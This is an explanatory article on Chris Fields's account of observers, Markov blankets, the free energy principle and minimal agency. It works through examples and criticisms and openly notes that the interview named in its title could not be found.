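# Chris Fields on Machine Learning Street Talk: observers, agency and physics

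## The interview and the ideas it assumes

Chris Fields is an independent scientist who works on the physics of observation. In his account, two physical systems interact by exchanging information across the boundary between them, and any system with such a boundary is an observer, whether or not it has a brain. Much of his recent work builds on the free energy principle, a mathematical description of how a thing stays distinct from its surroundings. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the principle to explain the brain and later extended it well beyond the brain. A search for Fields's interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk found no recording, transcript or show notes, and his name is not in any of the 100 episode titles in a listing that runs from 1 October 2024 to 2 November 2026. This account of his views is therefore based on his papers, lectures and recorded conversations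 with other people.

Fields took a physics degree at Louisiana State University in 1977 and a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Colorado in 1985, according to the Allen Discovery Center, a biology research centre at Tufts University. He worked first in experimental physics, then in the philosophy of science, then in genome informatics, the use of computers to analyse DNA sequences, and later in quantum information and cognition. Since 2014 he has collaborated with the Tufts biologist Michael Levin on what the centre calls "scale-free models", descriptions that apply in the same form to a molecule, a cell or an animal. The models concern how living things recognise objects, place them in space and time, and treat them as the same objects in later encounters. Fields outlines his career and his reasons for taking up the free energy principle in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion*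 with Levin and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms.

Tim Scarfe runs Machine Learning Street Talk, which covers AI, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, regularly co-hosts. Both know the free energy principle well. They interviewed Friston for 81 minutes in the episode *Why Intelligence Can't Get Too Large* (2025). In another episode, *The Physics of Survival*, Duggar interviews the free energy researcher Maxwell Ramstead, and the episode notes list a paper by Fields and colleagues that restates the principle for quantum systems.

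Listeners who have not followed those episodes need some background, much of which Fields supplied in 2023 in six lectures that appear in the Active Inference Institute's *Physics as Information Processing*. The first lecture is a history. According to the Institute's *Course Syllabus*, it covers Boltzmann on entropy and energy, Church and Turing on computation, Shannon on information, the "black box" methods of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of the Markov blanket, before turning to black holes. Ashby's black box is a system that an investigator can study only through its inputs and outputs. Pearl's definition expresses that limitation in terms of probability.

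### The Markov blanket

For example, a bacterium might swim in water that contains aspartate, an amino acid it can feed on. Its external states are the conditions outside, especially the concentration of aspartate nearby. Its sensory states are the states of its surface receptors, each of which either holds an aspartate molecule or is empty. Its internal states are the chemistry inside, including the signalling proteins that respond to the receptors. Its active states are the directions in which its flagella turn. Turning one way drives the bacterium forward, and turning the other way makes it tumble and head in a new direction.

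Influence runs round these four in a loop. The concentration outside changes the receptors, the receptors change the signalling proteins, the proteins switch the flagella, and the flagella carry the bacterium into water where the concentration is different. There is no direct path from the outside to the inner chemistry, and none from the inner chemistry to the outside. The sensory and active states together form the Markov blanket. Write μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, and the defining condition is

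p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

This condition means that someone who already knows the state of the receptors and flagella can infer nothing more about the chemistry inside by learning the concentration outside. The bacterium's chemistry is still quite closely correlated with its surroundings, and the blanket accounts for all of that correlation.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables in a model, so it need not match the cell membrane, which is a layer of fat and protein. Duggar compared the two while interviewing Ramstead, in an exchange quoted in *The Physics of Survival*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the analogy works well as a picture. The two differ if, for example, aspartate also enters the cell through a transporter that the model leaves out. The outside then affects the inside by a route missing from the blanket, the equation fails, and the modeller has to add the transporter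 to the blanket.

Memory causes a subtler problem. A swimming bacterium keeps a chemical record of the past few seconds, which it uses to compare the present concentration with the earlier one. Because receptor binding is noisy, this record contains information about the water outside that the receptors' current state lacks. The inside and outside of the cell therefore remain correlated even when the present states of the receptors and flagella are held fixed. They become independent if one conditions on the blanket's whole history or counts the record as part of the blanket. So the absence of a direct path between inside and outside does not guarantee a Markov blanket at every moment, and anyone who applies the free energy principle to a real cell needs to argue that the blanket exists.

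Fields was using the idea well before the 2023 lectures. *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding*, which he wrote with colleagues in 2017, compares three ways of describing an agent whose actions on an object have good or bad consequences for the agent. The first is the eigenform, a term from cybernetics for an object understood as whatever stays stable under an observer's repeated actions. The other two are Donald Hoffman and Chetan Prakash's "conscious agent" formalism and Pearl's Markov blanket as Friston had applied it to biology. All three describe an agent that interacts with the world only through an interface, and Fields carried this feature over into physics.

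### Variational free energy

The free energy principle starts from the fact that some things persist. A living bacterium occupies a tiny fraction of the states its molecules could be in, and in most of the others it would be dead. Over time, some conditions are therefore common for it and others very rare. The surprise of a sensory state s is −ln p(s), the negative logarithm of its probability, which is small for common states and large for rare ones. A thing that persists keeps its average surprise low.

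Surprise is usually hard to calculate, because p(s) is a sum over every way the world might have produced s. Variational free energy gets round this with a quantity that is easier to compute and never smaller than the surprise:

F = KL[q(x) || p(x|s)] − ln p(s)

Here x is the hidden state of the environment, which the system cannot observe directly, and s is the sensory state. The term p(x|s) is the probability of each hidden state given that sensory state, calculated by Bayes's rule. The term q(x) is the probability of each hidden state that the system's internal states encode, which the literature calls the system's belief. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(x) is from p(x|s) and is the sum over x of q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x|s)]. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so F cannot fall below the surprise.

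In this form the formula seems to require the very quantities that are hard to get. Rearranged, it does not:

F = Σ q(x) [ln q(x) − ln p(x, s)]

This version needs only the belief and the joint probability p(x, s), called the generative model, which combines how likely each state of the world is with how likely each sensation is in that state.

In a small example, food is present or absent, with a prior probability of 0.5 each. A certain smell occurs with probability 0.8 when there is food and 0.2 when there is none. An animal detects the smell. The joint probabilities are 0.4 for the smell with food and 0.1 for the smell without food, so the total probability of the smell is 0.5. Its surprise is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). By Bayes's rule, the correct belief is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, for food and 0.2 for no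 food.

| Belief after the smell (food, no food) | KL term, nats | Free energy F, nats |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), unchanged | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| (0.8, 0.2), correct | 0 | 0.69 |
| (1, 0), certain of food | 0.22 | 0.92 |

F equals the surprise only when the animal holds the correct belief. If the animal ignores the smell, F is 0.22 nats higher than the surprise. With these numbers, the excess happens to be exactly the same if the animal jumps to certainty.

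Revising its beliefs can't lower the animal's free energy any further. To do that, it has to act to change what it senses. Active inference means reducing free energy in both ways, by revising beliefs and by acting on the environment. In the example so far, acting doesn't help because smell and no smell are equally probable and so equally surprising. But if the animal's model gives food a probability of nine in ten, the smell has a surprise of 0.30 nats and its absence has a surprise of 1.35 nats. The animal can then reduce its surprise by moving to where the smell is. The expectation of food explains behavior that other theories explain by a desire for food.

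This answers an old objection, that a creature trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. An animal that expects to eat would find a room without the smell of food surprising. But most of the explanation now depends on these expectations, so the theory needs an account of where they came from. The usual account is that they come from evolution in animals and from a designer in machines.

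Choosing between future actions takes one more step, since the animal cannot yet know what it will sense. Active inference models give each plan a score, its expected free energy, which favours plans that lead to expected sensations and plans that reduce uncertainty. With the even prior again, an animal that has not yet sniffed has an uncertainty of 0.69 nats. A sniff will lower this to 0.50 whatever the result, so sniffing is worth 0.19 nats before the animal gains any food from it. According to the programme notes for an October 2024 episode of Machine Learning Street Talk, Sanjeev Namjoshi, a machine learning engineer who has written a book on active inference, stressed this built-in curiosity as an advantage over conventional methods. He also said active inference was at about the stage deep learning had reached in the early 2000s, still short of good tools and users.

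### The principle and the models

Evidence bears differently on the free energy principle and active inference, though the terms are often used interchangeably. The principle is a claim about description. If a system keeps a Markov blanket over time, its internal and active states can be described as minimising variational free energy. Ramstead told Duggar that generating a thing which sustains itself is "rigorously and absolutely equivalent" to minimising free energy with respect to a generative model. If so, no observation of a persisting system could count against the principle, just as no bridge could count against the calculus used to design it. The mathematics could still be wrong, or its assumptions could fail to fit a particular system. Lance Da Costa, a mathematician who trained with Friston, has worked on the mathematics, deriving the principle from basic assumptions about how agents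 and environments interact, and he discussed that work on the show in November 2023. The cell with a memory is a case where the assumptions don't fit.

How much such a description explains is disputed. Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) is one recent critical book on the subject. The MIT Press Podcast's *A Drive to Survive* (2026), an interview about the book, places the principle in the cybernetic tradition, which analyses both guided missiles and animals as systems that use feedback to hold steady against disturbance. That breadth makes the principle attractive to someone looking for scale-free models, as Fields is, but it also means that the principle alone cannot distinguish a missile from an animal. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with Tim Jackson, Karl Friston, and Chris Fields*, Fields, Friston, Levin and Jackson began with the related issue of realism and how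 the picture depends on coarse-graining, the choice to describe a system by fewer variables than it has.

Unlike the free energy principle, an active inference model specifies which hidden states there are, how probable each sensation is in each of them, what the system expects and what it can do, and from these it predicts behaviour. The food example is such a model, and it predicts that a person who knows the odds and has just noticed the smell will put the chance of food at 0.8. If people in an experiment say 0.7 instead, the model is wrong as specified. The free energy principle is unaffected, because lowering the assumed prior from 0.5 to about 0.37 makes 0.7 the correct answer.

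A researcher who can adjust the prior after every result can fit almost any result, so a fair test must set the prior in advance or check it against new data. Here, people who do not notice the smell provide an easy check. They should put the chance of food at 0.20 under the original prior and at about 0.13 under the adjusted one. If their answers match neither figure, adjusting the prior has not fixed the model, and the fault lies in the assumed smell probabilities or in the assumption that people combine the evidence by Bayes's rule.

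## How Fields defines an observer

*A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (Fields, Friston and colleagues, 2022) derives Fields's view of observers from quantum theory and uses it to restate the free energy principle.

### Two systems and N questions

Fields starts with a physical system U that exchanges nothing with anything outside it, and divides it into two parts, A and B. Each part is the other's whole environment. Because U is closed, it evolves unitarily, meaning its state changes without gain or loss of information.

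Fields and colleagues next assume that A and B are not entangled, or more precisely that their entanglement entropy is close to zero. Two qubits, quantum systems that each give 0 or 1 when measured, illustrate this quantity. In the joint state |0⟩|0⟩, each qubit has a state of its own, and their entanglement entropy is zero. In the joint state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, their results always agree, neither has a definite state of its own, and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two qubits. The assumption is reasonable if the interaction between A and B is weak compared with the activity inside each system, and if the time is too short for much entanglement to build up.

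The energy of U is now the energy inside A, plus the energy inside B, plus an interaction term:

H_AB = βᵏ k_B Tᵏ Σᵢ αᵢᵏ Mᵢᵏ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H_AB | The interaction Hamiltonian, an operator whose possible values are the energies A and B exchange |
| k | A or B, depending on whose side the formula describes |
| Mᵢᵏ | Question number i, an operator with two possible values, +1 and −1 |
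| N | The number of questions; the sum runs from i = 1 to N |
| αᵢᵏ | The weight of question i, between 0 and 1; the weights add up to 1 |
| k_B | Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin |
| Tᵏ | The temperature of system k |
| βᵏ | A number no smaller than ln 2, and larger for a system that uses energy less efficiently |

A "question" here is a physical operation with two possible results, so a stone can perform one. The N questions commute, so their order does not affect the results. Quantum theory also has questions that do not commute, such as those about position and momentum. An observer can switch between these but cannot perform both in one exchange.

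Each exchange selects one of 2ᴺ possible strings of N yes-or-no answers, so A and B each learn at most N bits from it.

A and B never observe each other's interiors. A can rule out any interior of B that would have produced different answers, but it cannot distinguish between interiors that would have produced the same answers. If B's answers repeat in a fixed cycle, B might be a simple clock or something as complicated as a galaxy. Ashby's investigator has the same problem with a black box, and in Fields's account every physical system has it.

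### The boundary as screen and blanket

In the physics of gravity, a holographic screen is a surface that encodes all the information that can pass between the regions on either side. The idea came from black holes, whose entropy grows with the area of the horizon rather than with the volume inside. The boundary between A and B fits the definition because its N bits are all the information either system gets from the other. It need not be a surface in space, because Fields and colleagues divide the possible states of U and assume nothing about where A and B are. They picture the boundary as a row of N qubits that belong to neither system. A sets the qubits and B reads them, then B sets them and A reads them.

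This alternation is also why they call the boundary a Markov blanket. A's active states correspond to setting the qubits, and its sensory states correspond to reading them, so A's actions are B's sensations and vice versa. Each side senses energy, since the answers are values of an energy.

The theory also avoids the problem that the bacterium's memory posed for its blanket. Fields and colleagues allow definite, classical information to exist only on boundaries, so a lasting record must be part of the blanket.

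### What gives the bits a meaning

A string such as 01101001 means nothing to A until something fixes what each bit is about, and quantum reference frames do this. Suppose B sets a qubit to "up" along an axis of its own. If A measures along the same axis, it gets "up" every time. If A's axis is at 60 degrees to B's, it gets "up" three times in four, and at right angles, half the time. A cannot distinguish errors caused by misaligned axes from ordinary noise. Fields and colleagues assume that each side chooses its measurement freely, so neither side's axis depends on the other's and the two can differ.

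Rulers, clocks and gyroscopes are also reference frames, but an observer can use them only if it already has a suitable internal frame. A system that cannot compare lengths internally, for example, cannot use a metre stick. No finite string of bits fully describes a quantum reference frame, so A cannot send its frame to B as data, and B cannot tell from the boundary which frame A is using.

Observers also use frames to pick out objects. A bacterium measures the salt around it without attributing it to any particular thing, but someone reading a laboratory meter has to recognise the meter, by features that stay the same, before interpreting the needle's position. In this account, objects are groups of bits on an observer's boundary, and observers with similar frames may agree about them.

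### The cost of a record

A memory cell that already holds a 0 or a 1 has to lose the old value before it can take a new one. This erasure turns two possible states into one and lowers the cell's entropy by k_B ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much entropy to appear elsewhere, which means at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. This is Landauer's principle, and at 300 K it gives

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

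Recording all the answers from an 8-bit boundary therefore takes at least 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, roughly a quarter of what a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its main fuel. This total is eight times Landauer's minimum energy for recording one bit. The interaction formula alone does not give it, because the formula's weights add up to 1 and its largest value stays the same however many questions there are. Fields and colleagues also derive a minimum time for recording a bit, roughly 30 femtoseconds (30 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at body temperature.

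An observer whose only boundary had eight bits could not record all of them, because its memory would have to fit on the same boundary. It would also need part of the boundary to take in energy and get rid of heat. Keeping n records of a region of e bits takes ne + log₂ n bits of memory, where log₂ n covers the labels that put the records in order. Two records of a 2-bit region take 5 bits of memory, so the region and memory together use 7 bits and leave one for the energy supply. Two records of a 3-bit region take 7 bits of memory, for a total of 10, which is more than the boundary has. The observer therefore has to look at a smaller region, keep fewer records or record in less detail.

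In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation with Chris Fields and Richard Watson #2*, Fields says that the memory may instead lie on a boundary between two internal components, as it does in the inner screen model of consciousness. That would ease the limit, but the observer would then need separate readers for memory and the outside world, and a label showing which reader produced each output. Fields thinks researchers wrongly take this labelling for granted.

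### Perfect prediction

The usual formula for variational free energy contains the states of A and B, which this theory leaves unspecified. Fields and colleagues replace it with a prediction error, defined as the distance between the table of probabilities A has learned from its records and the correct table. Each table gives the probabilities for what will appear next on some part of the boundary, given what has appeared already. Under the quantum free energy principle, A will act to minimise this error for each reference frame it can use. The error comes from noise, including mismatched frames, and from incomplete learning.

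A's prediction error could fall to zero only if A contained an exact copy of B's reference frame, because what B writes on the boundary depends on that frame and no finite record describes it completely. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state from one system to another. Fields and colleagues conclude that A and B could not be separate if the error reached zero. They would have to be entangled, so A would have no state of its own and would no longer be a separate observer. Their example is an atom that absorbs a photon, after which the photon is no longer a distinct thing. They also hold that unitary evolution drives every closed system towards entanglement. They therefore call the free energy principle asymptotically equivalent to unitarity and conclude that every quantum system must obey the principle.

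The connection between prediction and entanglement is well founded. If the state of U is completely specified, any correlation between A and B is entanglement, so an A that has learned anything about B is already slightly entangled with it. The equivalence with unitarity is much less secure. The no-cloning theorem does not prevent separate systems from being in the same state, and an experimenter can easily prepare two unentangled electrons with the same spin. Nor does unitary evolution always end in entanglement. Two qubits whose interaction energy depends only on whether their values agree can alternate indefinitely between no entanglement and maximum entanglement. Large systems usually take so long to return to an unentangled state that the claim is plausible for most of them, but it is not plausible for all systems. Even where both processes end in entanglement, they need not be the same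 process.

Fields and colleagues expect real systems to fall short of this limit and predict only as well as they feasibly can. *The Physics of Survival* quotes an exchange on a similar point, in which Duggar asked Ramstead how a part of a system could ever represent the whole exactly. Ramstead replied that a simplified model's errors are useful, because without them the system would have no signal for correcting itself.

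### Who draws the boundary

The derivation starts by dividing U into A and B, without specifying who divides it. In the conversation with Watson, Fields says that the boundary between system and environment "is drawn by us". He is criticising the standard account of decoherence, the process in which contact with the surroundings removes a system's quantum superpositions. In the textbook case, air molecules strike a dust particle, which removes its superposition and leaves a record of its position in the air. Fields objects that physicists treat this process as objective even though they decide where the particle ends and the air begins. He would instead make quantum states relative to an observer. But this risks being circular, since an observer is a system with a boundary, and the boundary now depends on an observer.

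The requirement that A and B are not entangled can rule out some ways of dividing U. For example, if U consists of three qubits and only the first two are entangled, separating the third from the others qualifies because the entanglement entropy is zero. Separating the first from the others gives an entropy of 1 bit, so that division does not qualify. If none of the qubits are entangled, every division qualifies and the physics gives no reason to prefer one. This is a problem for anyone who wants the number of observers in the world to be a matter of fact, but not if a boundary is only a way of describing U.

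Duggar has discussed boundaries on Machine Learning Street Talk, mostly to defend them. In the episode *Autopoietic Enactivism and the Free Energy Principle*, he compared a Markov blanket with a cell membrane. He aimed the comparison at enactivists, who explain life by the way an organism continually produces and maintains itself, and who in his view resist any link between that organisation and physical structure. Duggar pointed out that a membrane is hardly a fixed structure, since its molecules come and go all the time.

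In the episode *The Physics of Survival*, Fields and Ramstead discussed a measure of "blanketness" that is zero for a perfect blanket and approaches zero as a system grows. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) uses the same result against Raja and colleagues, who had argued that the free energy principle requires Markov blankets and that some interesting systems have none. The result applies to "soft" blankets, which let some influence through, though a little influence may not matter much in practice. The bigger difficulty is that if almost any two parts of a large system have a soft blanket between them, having one does not distinguish a cell from an arbitrary collection of molecules, so the modeller still has to choose which blankets to use.

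### The technical critique

Even when the boundary is agreed, the classical argument for the principle has gaps. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined Friston's 2013 argument that the inside of any system with a Markov blanket will appear to infer what is outside. They found two definitions of the blanket in this literature, neither of which implies the other. One requires no direct influence between inside and outside, and the other is the probability condition from the bacterium example. One of their counterexamples has four variables, one each for the external, sensory, active and internal states. The internal and external variables don't directly influence each other, but the probability condition fails because a coefficient that must be zero is −12/85, or about −0.14.

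They also found counterexamples to the free energy lemma, the step that redescribes the system's motion as a descent on variational free energy. Even where the lemma holds, the system's "belief" can be wrong by any amount. If free energy exceeds surprise by 5 nats in every state, the two slope the same way everywhere, so a system can move downhill on both without ever closing the gap, and its motion is no evidence that it has inferred anything.

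Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, answered the first draft of the critique. They accepted that the two definitions differ and that early papers had left an assumption unstated. In their view, the principle applies only to systems that meet both definitions and further limits on how the flow of states can circulate across the blanket. They called the unlimited gap "unremarkable" and related it to the difference between exact and approximate inference.

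In their 2021 revision, Biehl and colleagues noted that the stricter limits in some later papers prevent the sensory states from acting directly on the internal ones, so the word "sensory" hardly fits. The general case in Friston's reply allows that influence. Newer versions of the principle also attach the belief to the most likely internal state for each state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues say their counterexamples don't apply to these versions, but point out that such a belief depends on the blanket alone, which makes it unclear what the internal states contribute.

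After this exchange, the classical principle still holds, but for a narrower class of systems than "anything that exists". Active inference models are unaffected, because modellers assume from the start that the agent minimises free energy. The counterexamples also do not apply directly to Fields's version, which is based on A and B being unentangled and on the argument about perfect prediction, rather than on Friston's equations of motion.

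### Map and territory

Even if the mathematics fits a system, the blanket and the beliefs might belong only to the scientist's model, and some critics accuse free energy theorists of confusing the map with the territory. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reply in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that there are two models, the scientist's model of the cell and the cell's model of its surroundings. The free energy principle is then a map of a part of the territory that itself behaves like a map, and there is no confusion as long as the two levels are kept separate.

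This shows that the principle is coherent, but it does not establish that cells have models in any interesting sense. For Ramstead and colleagues, one system represents another if its states can serve as estimates of the other's states, and they call one version of this idea "very trivial". By that standard, a stone that warms in the sun represents the weather. They also argue that the principle yields the best possible model of such a system, using the maximum entropy principle, a rule for choosing the probabilities that assume least beyond what is known. But the best available model can have features that the system lacks. They accept that modellers sometimes mistake such features for real ones, and *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) grants that users of the principle could in theory do the same.

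Friston is more cautious in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast discussion with Jackson, where he says only that a system looks as if it is making inferences. In the same discussion, Jackson describes literalism as the view that a description matches the thing itself one to one, and Fields answers that this is "forbidden by the physics". His answer fits the N-bit limit, since no observer could check a complete description of B's interior. But an incomplete description could still put the boundary in the right place. Fields's remark to Watson that we draw the boundary ourselves suggests he doubts there is a right place for it.

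## Minimal agency: how little a system needs in order to act

Fields counts the system inside a boundary as an observer, whoever draws the boundary, and he requires little more of an agent. In the dialogue *The Physics of Free Will*, his interviewer, Gunnar, suggests that physical systems then look less like billiard balls than like "minimal agents of some kind" that exchange information and act on it. Fields agrees, and adds that nothing's behaviour is "completely determined by the events in its past light cone", meaning everything that could have affected it without travelling faster than light. A minimal agent is therefore a system that has a boundary, exchanges information across it, and behaves in ways its past does not wholly determine.

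The exchange already involves a minimal kind of action, because a system that gets an answer has affected whatever supplied it. This is why Fields and colleagues say that no physical process is "passive perception". The claim about the past is much bigger, and Fields bases it on a theorem.

### The free will theorem

Fields sums up the free will theorem for Gunnar as "If anything has free will, everything does." The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published the theorem in 2006 and strengthened it in 2009. According to the theorem, if the past does not fix what a physicist chooses to measure about a particle, then it does not fix the particle's response either.

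The 2009 proof has three premises. The first is that measuring the square of a spin-1 particle's spin along three perpendicular directions gives 1 twice and 0 once, in some order. The second is that a laboratory can prepare two of these particles as twins, which give the same result when measured along the same direction. The third is that two experimenters, too far apart for light to pass between them during the experiment, can each choose freely what to measure, and that neither choice affects the other's result.

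Alice measures her particle along three perpendicular directions, and Bob measures its twin along one direction from a list of 33. If the past had fixed both particles' responses, there would be a table giving 0 or 1 for each of Bob's 33 directions before he chose one. Alice's results would have to match the table whichever three directions she picked, so it could never give 0 for two perpendicular directions or 1 for three mutually perpendicular ones. Because the sets of three share directions, each entry restricts others, and it is impossible to fill in all 33 without breaking this rule. The past therefore did not fix the responses.

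"Free" here means only that nothing earlier determines the result. The decay of a uranium atom is free in this sense if nothing in the atom's past determines when it happens, even though the atom doesn't deliberate.

Fields describes the second paper as showing that everything has free will under any physically reasonable notion of observation. His description omits one of the theorem's premises, that the experimenters choose freely. A determinist can reject that premise by holding that the past correlates the experimenters' choices with the particles, a position known as superdeterminism. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics is also deterministic, and it avoids the theorem's conclusion by letting a choice in one place affect a result far away.

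The proof also doesn't cover "everything". An electron has spin ½, and the square of its spin is the same along every direction, so the puzzle about the table doesn't arise. Fields recalls that when Conway and Kochen were asked whether they really meant electrons, they answered "Yes". John Bell's 1964 theorem gives better support for electrons, because it starts from similar premises and uses the statistics of many pairs of particles to rule out a fixed response.

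### From an undetermined response to an agent

A Geiger counter near a radioactive source clicks at unpredictable moments, but no one thinks it decides when to click, so agency must require more than unpredictability. Fields and colleagues also require the system to divide its boundary bits among different functions. Like the eight-bit observer that kept two records, it uses some bits for observation, some for memory and the rest for energy.

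Swapping any two of a system's bits makes no difference if its dynamics act on all its bits alike. In the eight-bit observer, however, swapping a memory bit with an observed bit would scramble both. Fields and colleagues define a nontrivial agent as a system whose internal dynamics breaks this swap symmetry. They describe trivial agents, which preserve the symmetry, as "inert", with internal states that have no functional significance.

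The division is free because nothing on the far side of the boundary determines it. The eight-bit observer, for example, could assign two bits to observation, five to memory and one to energy in 168 ways. Fields and colleagues assume that a system's choice among such divisions is free, and they take that free choice as a sign of agency.

But the definition does not mention freedom. A fully deterministic machine could break the symmetry, and a particle with undetermined responses could leave it intact. The freedom they assume is also weaker than the theorem's, since it requires only that one system's choice of reference frame be uncorrelated with the other's. Two clocks from different factories can be out of step even if the past fixes every tick of both. So the free will theorem is neither necessary nor sufficient for nontrivial agency, which depends on the memory and the division of labour.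 Both are compatible with determinism.

### From a particle to a person

An electron has a boundary, and in Fields's view its past does not determine its responses. If it used no memory, it would be a trivial agent. But Fields is reluctant to call particles simple. He points out that Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to calculate how particles interact, become larger and more complicated as the energy rises, so there may be more happening than anyone knows.

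A rock is much bigger than an electron, but it too would be a trivial agent. A kilogram of quartz contains about 3 × 10²⁵ atoms. If their undetermined contributions are independent, the average fluctuates only about 2 × 10⁻¹³ times as much as a single atom's contribution, far too little to affect how the rock rolls downhill. Rocks can hold records, as when lava preserves the direction the Earth's magnetic field had when it cooled, but nothing in the rock compares that record with a later reading.

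A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C barely meets the definition of a nontrivial agent. At 20 °C, the heating is on if the room was last at 19 °C and off if it was last at 21 °C. The position of the switch is therefore a one-bit memory that affects what happens next. The metal strip that bends with temperature serves as a reference frame, and the mains supplies the energy.

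A bacterium has more frames, including ones for food and salt, and a chemical memory. It also rebuilds its own parts. Fields asks Gunnar what an *E. coli* can understand about its environment. In these terms, the answer depends on its frames and how much it can remember. A person also has frames that pick out lasting objects, including their own body, so they can have a model of themselves. Fields himself stresses people's ability to imagine things, build theories and formulate new questions, and he thinks the inventions of language and writing each greatly extended this ability.

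The only difference in kind in this series is between the rock and the thermostat. Later differences are of degree, and not along a single scale. Gunnar mentions Levin's point that a society need not be more intelligent than its members. Fields replies that one first has to specify the society's environment and what it can sense and do there. He says that he and a cell would each be hopeless in the other's environment.

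Fields also applies the idea to the environment. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation #1 between Chris Fields, Richard Watson, and Mike Levin*, he describes physics as a theory of communication between agents and says that the environment is an agent with "its own agenda". Levin responds that biologists' models usually give the environment no agency, apart from a few parasites and competitors. The exchange between a bacterium and its environment is symmetric, so if the bacterium is an observer, everything outside it, taken together, is one too. This only partly supports Fields, because whether the environment is a *nontrivial* agent depends on its internal dynamics, which the bacterium cannot see. Its "agenda" might be only a tendency to reduce its own errors in predicting the bacterium.

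Fields remarks to Watson that people tend to treat a system's power supply as something separate, although power and information come from the same environment and may be linked there in ways the system cannot detect. The link is clear for the bacterium, since aspartate is both a signal and a food.

### The rock objection

Agency could be a useful concept even if a rock counts as some kind of agent, though a critic may say that so broad a label explains nothing. Everything from a pebble to a person has mass, and mass is useful because its different values predict different behaviour. Agency could work the same way if there were something to measure, and Fields's theory supplies candidates: the number of bits on the boundary, the frames a system can use, and the records it can keep. The theory also puts the rock and the thermostat in different categories.

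That line is hard to find in practice. Fields and colleagues say that a system computes a function if its physical states can be translated into strings of bits so that the physical changes match the steps of the computation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, with enough freedom in choosing the translation, ordinary objects such as rocks implement any finite computation. The usual fix is to require that the translation also hold for inputs the system never received. The thermostat meets this requirement because the heating would have come on if the room had been colder, whereas no part of the rock would have responded in a similar way.

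Applying the repair requires knowing how the system works inside, but the theory itself limits that knowledge. According to Fields and colleagues, an observer on the other side of a system's boundary cannot detect how the system divides that boundary up, and no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system implements a given reference frame. An engineer who has taken a thermostat apart can be confident about how to classify it, but any classification of an unfamiliar system as a trivial or nontrivial agent is a hypothesis. The objection is therefore strongest where agency is in doubt, which is where a definition would be most useful.

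### Planning

Jeff Beck, who approaches intelligence through Bayesian statistics, faced the same objection in Machine Learning Street Talk's *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (2026). He accepts that if anything that executes a policy is an agent, then a rock is one, because a policy is only a relation between inputs and outputs. He describes an agent as "a really sophisticated object", with internal states that represent things over long timescales and behaviour that depends on context. He says people who want more than this usually mean planning and counterfactual reasoning, which concern how a system computes its policy.

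Tim Scarfe, the host, asked whether agency could be measured. Beck suggested transfer entropy, which measures how much one process's past improves predictions of another's future beyond what the second process's own past provides. A relay that repeats each toss of a fair coin one step later scores 1 bit per step, because its past outputs don't help predict the next one, but the toss fully determines it. The relay is simple, so the score alone is a poor guide to agency. Beck would use such measures to estimate how long inputs keep influencing a system, which distinguishes the relay from a person much better.

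Scarfe objected that a simple mapping from inputs to outputs does not seem to be an agent. He imagined recording the steps an agent took and replaying them. The recording would repeat the behaviour, but it would not have agency, because it never considered any alternatives. Beck agreed that considering alternatives is the fundamental feature of agency, but said that a planner and a mapping can behave identically, so an observer may have to look inside the system to tell them apart.

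When that is impossible, Beck chooses the simplest model that fits. A table listing a response to every combination of 10 yes-or-no inputs needs 1,024 entries, and one for 20 inputs needs more than a million. If a model that plans ahead predicts the same behaviour with 40 parameters, he will use that model and call the system an agent. This method gives a working answer where Fields's definition gives none, but it makes agency partly a fact about the observer's best model. Fields could hardly object, since he also treats quantum states and boundaries as relative to an observer. The two disagree about the thermostat, which has the memory and division of labour that Fields requires but never compares possible futures. Beck would give it a low degree of agency, and he dislikes drawing a threshold anywhere.

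Scarfe also described Duggar's view that an agent is a type of computation that has access to the state of its surroundings and can act on them. In this view, the strength of its agency depends on the type of computation it performs. Agents more complex than a thermostat could therefore differ in kind, whereas Fields and Beck see only differences of degree.

### Self-maintenance

In *A Drive to Survive*, Kathryn Nave argues that living things differ from everything else in this series because they have to keep rebuilding themselves. A thermostat that loses power is still a thermostat and will work again when the power returns, but a swimming bacterium that stops rebuilding its proteins and membrane soon stops being a bacterium. Because the bacterium's existence depends on what it does, its activity matters to the bacterium itself, whereas the thermostat's target of 20 °C matters only to the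 people in the room.

In Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, the argument extends to how organisms come into being. Assembling an organism one part at a time, as one can a machine, is almost impossible because its parts depend on one another from the start. One has to begin with a protocell, a simple forerunner of the cell.

Gunnar objected that there are crucial differences between a particle and a cell. He cited the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who had argued in a conversation with Fields and Levin that something significant changes once a system is a cell. Fields accepted that the cell is the smallest known thing that seems to keep itself going. When Gunnar asked whether this self-maintenance was the same as the computation Fields had been describing, Fields answered, "Not quite." Molecules and his laptop compute, he said, although they cannot rebuild themselves from their own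 components. He added that an observer has to pick out self-maintaining systems, using whatever model it has of its surroundings.

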